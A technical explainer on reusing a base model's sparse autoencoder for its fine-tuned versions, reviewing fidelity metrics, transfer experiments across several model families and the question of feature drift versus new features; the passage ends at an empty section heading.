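# Adapting a base model's sparse autoencoder to fine-tuned versions of the model, and whether low-rank adapters can replace full retraining

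## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why does fine-tuning the model put it in doubt?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as Python code or mathematical notation, so SAEs have become a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

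An SAE describes the activations of one particular model, but developers usually fine-tune a model, training it further so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or does better on a narrow task. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the activations, so a dictionary learned from the old activations may describe the new ones badly. Anyone who wants to interpret the fine-tuned model can train a new SAE from scratch or use the old one, perhaps after some adjustment. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates large weight matrices by training relatively few parameters, is an obvious candidate for that adjustment.

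### Activations, features and the dictionary

A transformer language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. Each layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The activation $x$ is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token, a list of $n$ numbers. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that later layers receive everything from earlier ones through the residual stream, so even a small error in it can hurt the model's predictions, while a fairly large error in a single layer's output often has little effect.

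SAEs rest on the hypothesis that much of an activation is a sparse linear combination of meaningful directions. A direction might stand for "this text is in French", and the further $x$ extends along it, the more strongly the model represents that property. There can be far more such directions than dimensions, as long as only a few are in use on any one token. Nobody knows in advance which directions the model uses, so the SAE has to learn them:

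$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $M$ rows, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Each row produces a score, the pre-activation, for how well $x$ matches one dictionary entry. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder then multiplies each surviving value $f_i$ by that entry's direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A feature, in the sense used from here on, is one entry with its encoder row, its decoder direction and its activation on each token. (Many papers say "latent".)

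Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the second penalty. For a given dictionary size and training method, fewer active features usually mean a worse reconstruction.

The main versions of the SAE differ in $\sigma$ and $S$. A ReLU SAE zeroes negative scores and penalises the sum of the feature activations (the L1 norm). A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled up in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest scores and needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes any score below it and leaves scores above it unchanged.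 It penalises the number of active features directly. A tiny change in a threshold does not change that number, so its ordinary gradient with respect to the threshold is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of the expected loss from the scores close to the threshold.

### One activation through a toy SAE

A small example has two-dimensional activations and a dictionary of four directions: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$, $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_4 = (-1, 0)$. The encoder rows equal the decoder directions, and the biases are zero. For the activation $x = (3.2, 3.9)$, the four scores are 3.2, 3.9, 5.04 and −3.2. The activation function then determines the feature values from these scores.

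| Activation function | Feature activations | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.2, 3.9, 5.04, 0 | (6.22, 7.93) | 25.40 |
| ReLU, encoder bias of −4 | 0, 0, 1.04, 0 | (0.62, 0.83) | 16.05 |
| TopK with $k = 1$ | 0, 0, 5.04, 0 | (3.02, 4.03) | 0.05 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds at 4.5 | 0, 0, 5.04, 0 | (3.02, 4.03) | 0.05 |

Plain ReLU keeps three overlapping features and overshoots by a factor of two. A negative bias gets rid of the two false positives, but the feature that remains comes out at about a fifth of its proper strength. This is the argument that Rajamanoharan and colleagues make for a threshold: it separates the decision about which features are active from the estimate of how active they are. (A trained ReLU SAE would do better than the toy, because its encoder rows can tilt away from the decoder directions. The L1 penalty still pushes activations towards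 zero.)

### Measures of sparsity and fidelity

L0 is the average number of active features per token, and for the toy with TopK it is 1. Reconstruction quality has several measures. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE with a trivial rival that always predicts the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

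An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. The measure treats all variance alike, whether or not the model makes any use of it.

Splicing measures how much the SAE's reconstruction error affects the model's predictions. The experimenter runs the model on ordinary text, replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at the SAE's layer, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. The resulting rise in next-token cross-entropy is the loss gap, also called delta LM loss or splice cost. It is usually stated in nats, the natural-logarithm unit. Across SAEs on nine models, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports gaps from 0.080 nats on Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 on Pythia-6.9B. The models' own losses are between 2.5 and 4.5 nats. A single direction can account for much of the gap. Restoring the activations' first principal component (the direction along which they vary most) cut the gap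 by 43.8% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 2.8% on Gemma-2-9B.

Many papers convert the loss gap into a percentage called loss recovered. The protocol in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is typical and takes three runs over the same 1,000 held-out sequences: a clean run, a run with the all-zero vector in place of $x$ (zero ablation), and a run with the SAE's reconstruction. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss gap}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

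An SAE that always outputs zero scores 0%, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out, and a perfect one scores 100%.

Almost any SAE scores well on loss recovered, because the baseline is the model with its residual stream deleted, which ruins its predictions. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 that recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with this SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. For the smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a clean loss of 1.70 nats and a zero-ablated loss of 10.37. On that scale, a loss gap of 0.1 nats lowers the score by just over one percentage point, and an SAE with a gap of half a nat, which multiplies the model's perplexity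 by 1.65, would still score 94%. Kissane and colleagues call the baseline very unrealistic. When a paper reports both loss recovered and the loss gap, the loss gap is more informative.

None of these measures tests whether the features are meaningful. An infinitely wide dictionary could reach an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction by giving every activation its own entry, but it would explain nothing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient, and adds tests of whether features match known concepts and whether intervening on them has clean effects.

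### What fine-tuning does to the activations

Full fine-tuning continues gradient descent from the pretrained weights on new examples and can change every weight. The residual stream at a given layer is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, so a change to any of those layers can shift $x$ even when the text is identical. Changes to later layers don't affect $x$ but change how the model uses it, so a feature can keep exactly the same activations and still have a different effect on the output.

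Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran the same pretraining text through the base and chat versions of several models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the chat models' activations stayed close to their base-model values, but the cosine similarity between paired activations fell below 0.9 on 13.0% of tokens in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers (medians across models). The input text usually changes too, since a chat model mostly processes formatted conversations that may have been rare in the SAE's training data.

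The toy SAE with JumpReLU thresholds at 4.5 is enough to show three ways in which the old dictionary can fail.

The autoencoder can reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations badly. Suppose fine-tuning makes one token's activation ten times larger, so that $x = (32, 39)$. Three features now exceed their thresholds instead of one, the reconstruction overshoots, and the error vector is about as long as the activation. Kissane and colleagues found this problem in practice on a small number of tokens with unusually large activations.

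Features can also turn on or off in the wrong places. If the activation shrinks by 15%, to (2.72, 3.315), the third feature's score drops to 4.28 and the feature turns off, although the direction of $x$ has not changed. In a worse case, $d_3$ might stand for legal language in the base model, while the fine-tuned model produces the same direction when it is about to decline a request. The SAE would reconstruct these activations as well as before, with the same L0 and FVU, but anyone who relied on the old label would misread the model.

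Finally, the dictionary can lack an entry for a direction that the fine-tuned model has started to use. If that direction is $(0, -1)$, an activation of $(0, -5)$ gets no positive scores, so no feature is active and the reconstruction is zero. A real SAE has thousands of entries, so it would more likely reconstruct part of the vector from loosely related features and leave the rest as error.

These failures need different repairs. A change of scale might need only new thresholds or small changes to the weights, while a feature with a new meaning needs a new label. A missing direction needs either a new dictionary entry or an existing one that we are willing to overwrite.

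### LoRA on an ordinary weight matrix

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed LoRA in *LoRA* as a way to fine-tune very large language models without updating all their parameters. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and trains a low-rank update next to it:

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B A x$$

Here $A$ has size $r \times k$, $B$ has size $d \times r$, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the output, so these changes all lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace. The constant $\alpha$ scales the update. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified layer. After training, the user can add the scaled product $BA$ to $W_0$ and run the model at its usual speed.

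Low-rank adaptation reduces the number of trainable parameters from $dk$ to $r(d + k)$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of 4,096 inputs and outputs and a rank of 8. At those sizes, there are 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices of the attention layers at rank 4 and shrank the stored checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB.

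The method works when the change a task requires is close to low-rank. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that it is, and found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys a large literature that builds on the same idea. But Hu and colleagues' finding is about language models learning tasks, and it does not automatically carry over to a dictionary whose thousands of features may each need a different correction.

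Work on SAEs involves LoRA in three ways, and results about one are little evidence about the others. A developer may have used it to fine-tune the model. An SAE-side adapter is a low-rank update to the SAE's own encoder or decoder. A model-side adapter is a low-rank update to the language model, trained so that the model works better with a frozen SAE spliced in. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tested both SAE-side and model-side adapters, but only with SAEs already trained on the model under study. His results show how to reduce an SAE's ordinary error, and they leave open whether the same adapters can compensate for changes to the model.

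### The choices, and the cost of starting again

Someone with a base SAE and a fine-tuned model has these options:

| Choice | What changes | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the base SAE | Nothing | Every feature and its label |
| Adapt it | Some or all SAE weights, directly or through an SAE-side adapter | The list of features, though their meanings may shift |
| Extend it | New features join the dictionary | The old features, if their weights stay frozen |
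| Retrain from scratch | The whole SAE | Nothing; features need new labels and have no given counterpart in the base SAE |
| Fit the model to the SAE | The language model, through a model-side adapter | The SAE, but the model is no longer quite the one in use |

Retraining is the natural standard for judging the other methods, since it lets the dictionary change freely to fit the new activations. For a single SAE, the amount of compute is manageable. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips for a dictionary of 131,000 features, or about a day for 8 billion tokens. That time excludes producing the activations, which for one site in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 TiB of disk. Training can also go wrong. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of features stopped activating altogether.

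Researchers who want to trace a computation through a model need SAEs at many layers, and training that many takes a lot of compute. Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, and training them took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Almost all of them are for base models, and training a full set for one fine-tuned version would take much of that compute again.

LoRA has meanwhile made fine-tuned versions much easier to produce and store. Hu and colleagues calculate that GPT-3 with a hundred different LoRA updates takes up 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. There is no comparable saving for a hundred retrained suites of SAEs. Kissane and colleagues think retraining a suite after every fine-tune may be prohibitively expensive, and that SAEs are more promising if people can reuse them unchanged or fine-tune them at a much lower cost.

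## How well does a base SAE work on the fine-tuned model if nothing is changed?

An unchanged base SAE often works almost as well on a chat model as an SAE trained on that chat model, as long as the test uses a middle layer and leaves out a few unusual tokens. Kissane and colleagues found this in July 2024, in the first systematic test of the question. They trained one SAE on the residual stream of a middle layer for each of the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, then swapped the SAEs within each pair. For training and the main tests, they used text from the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text, without any chat formatting.

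### The swap on Mistral and Qwen

The Mistral SAEs sit at layer 16 and have about 131,000 features. With the unusual tokens left out, the four combinations of SAE and model came out as follows:

| SAE trained on | Spliced into | L0 | Loss gap (nats) | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 0.12 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
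| Chat | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 0.28 | 96.82% | 52.6% |

On the chat model, the base SAE scores almost as well as the chat SAE on loss recovered, at 98.85% against 99.01%. The zero-ablation baseline is 8.67 nats above the clean loss, so the base SAE adds 0.100 nats of loss and the chat SAE 0.086, which makes the base SAE's increase about 16% larger. (The rounded loss gaps in the table would make it 25%.) The difference in reconstruction is larger. The base SAE misses 39.1% of the variance and the chat SAE 30.8%, so the base SAE has 27% more error. It also uses 25 more features per token, so it would probably look somewhat worse at equal L0.

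This is still a good result for an unadapted SAE, because the loss gap of 0.10 nats is no larger than the SAE's gap on the base model it was trained on. In the reverse swap, however, the chat SAE more than doubled the loss gap on the base model.

On Qwen, the base SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations less well than the chat SAE does, but splicing it in harms the model's predictions less. It misses 40.8% of the variance, against 23.9% for the chat SAE, yet raises the loss by only 0.24 nats, against 0.43. A plausible explanation is that the test text, the Pile, favours the base SAE. Qwen's chat version has a loss of 2.99 nats on the Pile, against 2.29 for the base version. An SAE that drops part of what chat training added may therefore push the model back towards the base version's better predictions of web text.

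If that is right, the advantage should disappear on text that the chat model writes itself, and it does. Kissane and colleagues had the chat models respond to instructions from the Alpaca dataset (about 50 for Mistral) and spliced in the SAEs only at the response tokens. On Qwen's responses, the base SAE raised the loss by 0.69 nats and the chat SAE by 0.58, the opposite order from the Pile. On Mistral's responses, the increases were 0.33 and 0.30, so the base SAE did slightly worse on both models. These samples are small, but they are closer to how people use a chat model.

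In the Mistral results, the change of text increased the loss gap much more than the change of SAE did. The chat SAE was trained on the chat model but not on chat responses, and its loss gap rose from 0.08 nats on the Pile to 0.30 on chat responses. Replacing it with the base SAE added only another 0.03.

Loss on the user's tokens is a poor measure of how well an SAE works on a chat model. On Alpaca prompts, the base SAE lowered the loss of Qwen's chat version by 0.51 nats, while the chat SAE raised it by 2.35. Chat training rewards a model for its responses, not for predicting what users will type, so a lower loss on user tokens doesn't mean that the SAE has preserved anything useful.

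### A few tokens with enormous activations

In Mistral's chat version, the activations that Kissane and colleagues left out come from 0.22% of tokens, nearly all of which are either the marker that opens every sequence (53%) or newlines (46%). Including them raised the base SAE's mean squared error on the chat model from 1,327 to 724,350, its L0 from 126 to 170, and its loss gap from 0.10 to 0.14 nats. For so few tokens to raise the average L0 by 44, about 20,000 features must be active on each one, which is the same scale failure as in the toy SAE.

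Errors at these positions also affect later tokens through the model's attention layers. For Qwen's chat version, 0.17% of tokens were enough to raise the base SAE's loss gap on the Pile from 0.24 to 0.70 nats. The chat SAE's gap is 0.43 nats, so these few tokens determine which SAE ranks better.

The chat SAEs worked well on the same tokens, and briefly fine-tuning the base SAE on 5 million tokens largely fixed the problem. Using the base SAE unchanged requires skipping those tokens, and a list of token types based on the base model will miss some of them. In Qwen's base version, every outlier is the opening marker, but in the chat version only 29% are, and the remaining 71% are other tokens within the first ten positions. A threshold on the activation's norm catches both groups.

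Later SAE suites mostly avoid such tokens from the start. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens, and Qwen-Scope filters out activations with norms above an unspecified threshold. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on an instruction-tuned model, they also left out the fixed markup that opens the user's turn, because its tokens have much larger norms. These exclusions make the SAEs easier to train and compare, but a good transfer score then doesn't measure how well the SAE works on the excluded positions, including chat markup that every conversation contains.

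### The model on which reuse failed

On Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE failed on ordinary tokens too. Even with the outliers removed, splicing it into the chat model at layer 9 raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12 nats. The explained variance was −1,499%, which means that the squared error was about 16 times the variance of the activations. The chat SAE raised the loss by only 0.06 nats on the same activations. Transfer in the other direction was even worse. With the chat SAE spliced in, the base model's loss reached 98.30 nats, compared with 12.45 nats when the activation was deleted. Nearly 7,000 of the SAE's 32,768 features were active on an average token.

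Kissane and colleagues attribute this failure to how much fine-tuning changed the weights, which differ unusually widely between the two Gemma versions compared with other pairs of base and fine-tuned models. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it is based on one failure.

A later fine-tune of the same model family fits the pattern. It is the instruction-tuned Gemma v1 2B trained further on Python code, so it is two rounds of fine-tuning away from the base model. Replacing layer 6 activations with a base SAE's reconstructions raises the loss by 0.51 nats on the base model and 4.21 on the Python version, with outliers removed. On the base model, 48.1% of the SAE's features are dead, meaning that they never activate in a sample of 256,000 tokens, compared with only 0.1% on the Python version. The revived features activate weakly, and they are a warning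 sign that the activations have moved into directions the SAE was not trained to handle.

Base SAEs again worked much better with Mistral-7B. MetaMath-Mistral-7B was fully fine-tuned for mathematics directly from the base model. A base SAE at layer 8 increases its loss by 0.16 nats, almost the same as for the base model, and the share of tokens on which each feature is active hardly changes. However, the test text for both fine-tunes came from the SAEs' original training data, with no separate sample of the mathematics or code that the models were tuned for.

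Nor is there anything about the Gemma name that rules out transfer. Gemma 2, the next generation, gave good results.

### Larger suites and newer chat models

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42, to compare with the base model's SAEs. They had the instruction-tuned model write 1,024 responses to prompts from the fine-tuning data of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then tested both kinds of SAE on those responses by splicing them into the model. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model. The gap was wider when measured by fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

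They suggest this happens because fine-tuning mostly "re-weights" features the base model already had and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. An SAE without the new features would then explain less variance but barely increase next-token loss. This hypothesis is reasonable, but a small effect on next-token loss is a weak reason to ignore a feature. A change that matters to a user, such as a tendency to refuse, might affect only a few tokens of a response and barely change the average loss.

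A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction-tuned activations are larger or smaller overall. For Gemma 2 9B, rescaling them by a single factor to match the base model's average norm lowered the L0 of individual SAEs, but made the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity very slightly worse.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) needed Gemma Scope's base SAEs to work unchanged on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B for a project on removing hazardous biology knowledge, *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. On 409,000 tokens of web text, the SAE added 0.8631 nats of loss on the base model and 0.8860 on the tuned one. They conclude from this small difference that the SAE transfers. But an added loss of 0.86 nats multiplies a model's perplexity by about 2.4, so although the SAE is about equally faithful to both models, it isn't very faithful to either.

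*Llama Scope* (2024) describes SAEs for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tests them on the instruction-tuned version with chat data. For one of the wider SAEs at layer 15, the loss gap was 0.162 nats on the base model and 0.090 on the tuned one, at the same L0. *Llama Scope* cautions against concluding from this that the SAE fits the tuned model better, because predicting chat text may just be more robust to SAE errors. Both the model and the text differ between the two measurements, and without an SAE trained on the tuned model, we can't tell how much of the 0.090 better training could remove.

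For that reason, the swaps by Kissane and colleagues and by Lieberum and colleagues are stronger evidence, since they put two SAEs into one model and test them on the same text. Even these comparisons are fairly easy on the base SAE, though. Kissane and colleagues trained their chat SAEs on the Pile, and Lieberum and colleagues trained theirs on pretraining documents wrapped in chat markup. Neither group trained a comparison SAE on the chat model's own responses. Such an SAE would presumably reconstruct those responses better, so the base SAE could fall further behind it.

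Developers of SAE suites differ on whether to train on the base or the tuned model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models and trains on the base version of all but Qwen3.5-27B, for which it uses the instruction-tuned version. *Llama Scope* relies on the transfer test just described. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains its SAEs on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, on the grounds that these are closer to what people deploy. However, its training text is FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of educational web pages, rather than the kind of conversations deployed models handle.

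### Where transfer weakens: the last layer and unfamiliar data

Most of these results come from the middle of the network. The deepest layer in the Gemma Scope comparison was layer 31 of 42, with a quarter of the model still above it. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers layers closer to the output, but in a less common type of model. A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of masked tokens and fills them in over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained matching SAEs on the base and instruction-tuned versions of one such model, Dream-7B, at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27, each with about 16,000 features.

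On the tuned model, the base SAEs and the tuned-model SAEs had nearly identical effects on the loss from layer 1 to layer 23, but their effects differed at layer 27, the deepest. The same pattern held when the tuned model wrote short responses to instructions. In that test, the base SAE at layer 27 raised the loss much more than the tuned-model SAE did. Wang and colleagues infer that the base SAE misses directions the tuned model needs for following instructions.

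One possible reason that only the deepest layer is affected is that fine-tuning changed more of the activations there. However, in ordinary left-to-right chat models, Galichin and colleagues found no larger share of strongly shifted activations in late layers than in early ones. Another possible reason is that the last layers prepare the output directly, so little computation remains to compensate for an error in a direction altered by tuning before it reaches the predictions. There is no direct evidence from Dream-7B for either explanation.

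The agreement at shallow layers also needs careful interpretation. In Dream-7B, splicing an SAE into an early layer can lower the loss, so the loss gap there does not directly measure damage. On the base model, the two layer-1 SAEs had visibly different explained variance but very similar effects on loss. Wang and colleagues also compute explained variance relative to the average squared length of the activations, without subtracting their mean, so an SAE gets credit for reproducing an offset that is the same on every token.

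A base model's SAE can transfer poorly to unfamiliar data even when the model has changed only by a low-rank update. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. It compares three configurations: the base model with a generic SAE, a LoRA-adapted model with the same SAE, and the LoRA-adapted model with an SAE trained for the new domain. Reusing the generic SAE becomes unreliable as the images differ more from those in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The reconstructions, the sparsity of the features, their selectivity for particular classes, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses the reconstructed activations all get worse. Retraining the SAE on the adapted model's activations recovers much of the loss.

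This is the clearest negative result after Gemma v1 2B. A LoRA fine-tune isn't necessarily a small change for the SAE, because a low-rank update can still move activations a long way within the directions it affects. But the three configurations don't separate the effect of adapting CLIP from the effect of the new images. Separating them would require a fourth configuration, the base model with an SAE trained for the new domain. If the generic SAE already fails on the unadapted model with the same images, much of the damage isn't caused by LoRA.

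The paper also finds that a common interpretability check, judging a feature by the images that activate it most, can overestimate the feature's quality under domain shift. The feature may also activate, more weakly, on many unrelated images, and the proposed score penalises this. For a reused SAE, this means looking at the full range of a feature's activations on the new data, not only its top examples.

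### What predicts whether a base SAE will transfer?

The size of the weight change can be a misleading predictor of how well a base SAE works on a modified model. Kissane and colleagues' result on Gemma v1 2B suggests this predictor, and it is convenient because anyone with both sets of weights can compute it without running either model. But Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, made a drastic change to GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B by pruning half of the attention and MLP weights to zero, and the original SAEs still worked.

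The pruning method, WANDA, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the norm of the input it acts on:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

It then removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row, which contribute least to the layer's output. Thousands of such changes can leave the activations almost unchanged, while a much smaller change along one important direction could shift them a lot. An SAE receives only the activations, so the distance between weights affects its performance only indirectly.

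At the layer-12 residual stream of the pruned Gemma 2 2B, the original SAE had a loss gap of 0.109 nats. Gupte and colleagues also trained an SAE from scratch on the pruned model. The new SAE explained slightly more variance (88.3% against 86.7%) but had a larger loss gap of 0.172 nats. They tried pruning the original SAE as a substitute for retraining, but its scores stayed about the same with a quarter of its weights removed.

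The retrained SAE may simply be weaker than the original, so this result does not prove that reuse beats retraining. The two SAEs differ in their training text as well as in their model. Gupte and colleagues trained theirs on the Pile and say the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on it too, but Lieberum and colleagues, who trained the Gemma Scope SAEs, say they did not use it. The RAVEL benchmark tests whether an intervention on an SAE can change one attribute of an entity without disturbing the others. Its results for the residual stream were mixed. The retrained SAE did better on attributes of cities (0.64 against 0.58 for a city's country), and the original did better on attributes of Nobel laureates (0.79 against 0.63 for the country of birth).

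Comparing the activations themselves is a more direct check. It takes only one pass of the same text through each model and doesn't require an SAE. In the two narrow fine-tunes described above, the average cosine similarity between paired activations was close to 1 for Mistral's mathematics version, where the SAE transferred, and 0.66 for Gemma's Python version, where it did not. Two cases are too few to set a threshold. The check also has to include the norms, because cosine similarity ignores length. The tenfold activation that broke the toy SAE has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the original.

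How well the SAE works also depends on its layer. Some developers freeze the early layers during fine-tuning, and an SAE on one of those layers gives exactly the same reconstructions as before on the same text. Evidence from Dream-7B suggests that a good result in the middle layers may not carry over to the last layer, so the last layer is worth testing separately.

The choice of text matters at least as much as the choice of layer. Web text is useful for comparing base and tuned models on equal terms, but it can overstate how well the base SAE works on the tuned model, as it did on Qwen. The tuned model's own output, in the domain where people will use it, is a better test. It should include the chat markup and the first few positions, with their results reported separately so that a few enormous activations don't dominate the average or go unnoticed in it.

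Agreement between whole activations seems to go along with agreement between single features. In the mathematics fine-tune of Mistral, the token-by-token activations of 1,000 sampled features had an average correlation of 0.958 between the base and tuned models. In the Python fine-tune of Gemma, the average was 0.39. The features' direct effects on the output vocabulary had similarities of 0.9996 and 0.952, but high values are nearly guaranteed because the SAE's decoder directions are the same for the base and tuned models. The measure mostly reflects how much the model's output layer has changed and does not depend on when the features are active.

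Even in the Gemma case, about 10% of the sampled features kept a correlation above 0.8. Some of them may still be usable although the SAE's overall reconstruction is worthless, but nobody has checked by hand whether they kept their meaning.

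## Does fine-tuning create new features or change when old ones fire?

The answer determines how much of the dictionary has to change. If the fine-tuned model uses existing directions in new ways, their entries need only new labels and perhaps new thresholds. The dictionary needs new entries for any directions that the base model never used.

Galichin and colleagues argue that much of the effect of fine-tuning comes from changes in when and how strongly existing features activate, which they call feature drift. Research with crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once, has instead found features that seem to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Both lines of work cover refusal in Gemma 2 2B, and they describe it in opposite ways.

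### Old features in new places

Galichin and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. Each SAE has 65,536 features, of which 100 are active per token, and learned from 2 billion tokens of pretraining text. The researchers then measured the FVU in three settings, changing first the text and then the model:

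| Model | Text | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Pretraining text | Starting point |
| Base | Chat conversations | About 5% higher |
| Chat | Chat conversations | Another 2–3% higher |

About two thirds of the deterioration therefore comes from the unfamiliar text rather than from fine-tuning. The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative increases or percentage points. The Qwen2.5 SAEs hardly deteriorated, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

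One explanation for such good transfer is that fine-tuning barely moves the activations. To test it, the researchers took only the pretraining tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. For these pairs they computed an explained ratio (ER) and an intersection ratio (IR):

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}))}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

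The ER divides the SAE's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. When the ER is below 1, the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. $F$ is the set of active features, and the IR is 1 if the same features are active in both models and 0 if no feature is active in both.

The ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and depths, and the IR from 0.1 to 0.5. If each activation has 100 active features, the two share about 18 at an IR of 0.1 and about 67 at an IR of 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the old dictionary still describes the altered activations, but with different features.

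### Does low overlap mean that features moved?

Low overlap could also mean that the SAE represents the chat activations badly and activates more or less arbitrary features. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reject it because the FVU rises by only 7–9%. But that figure is an average over all tokens of chat text, while the overlap was measured on the most altered tokens of pretraining text, so the SAE could still fail on the tokens that fine-tuning changed most.

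The ER covers the right tokens, but it is an easy test to pass. The filter keeps only pairs that are far apart, which makes the denominator large, so even an SAE with a sizeable error can score below 1. At an ER of 0.5, the error's squared length is still half that of the whole change that fine-tuning made. That error could include a new direction that the dictionary lacks.

The overlap needs a baseline as well. A small disturbance can move features near the TopK cutoff above or below it. If a random shift of the same size also reduced the overlap to 0.3, the low IR would reflect the SAE's sensitivity, and we could learn little from it about fine-tuning.

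The SAEs that Galichin and colleagues trained on the chat models are another reason for doubt. They were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the base SAEs, but still reconstructed chat activations better at every depth. The base SAEs were about 9% worse. Part of that advantage surely comes from training on chat text. The study doesn't include an SAE trained on the base model with the same chat text, which would show how much of the advantage comes from the change in the model.

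Drift also can't fully explain the changes in every fine-tune. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning of CLIP, an image-and-text model, pushes the original SAE's FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the mean activation. It also finds that about 80% of the features are replaced, and concludes that fine-tuning changed the basis of the representation. Because the original SAE no longer reconstructs the activations, the low feature overlap is not evidence that old features moved to new places.

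### The refusal test

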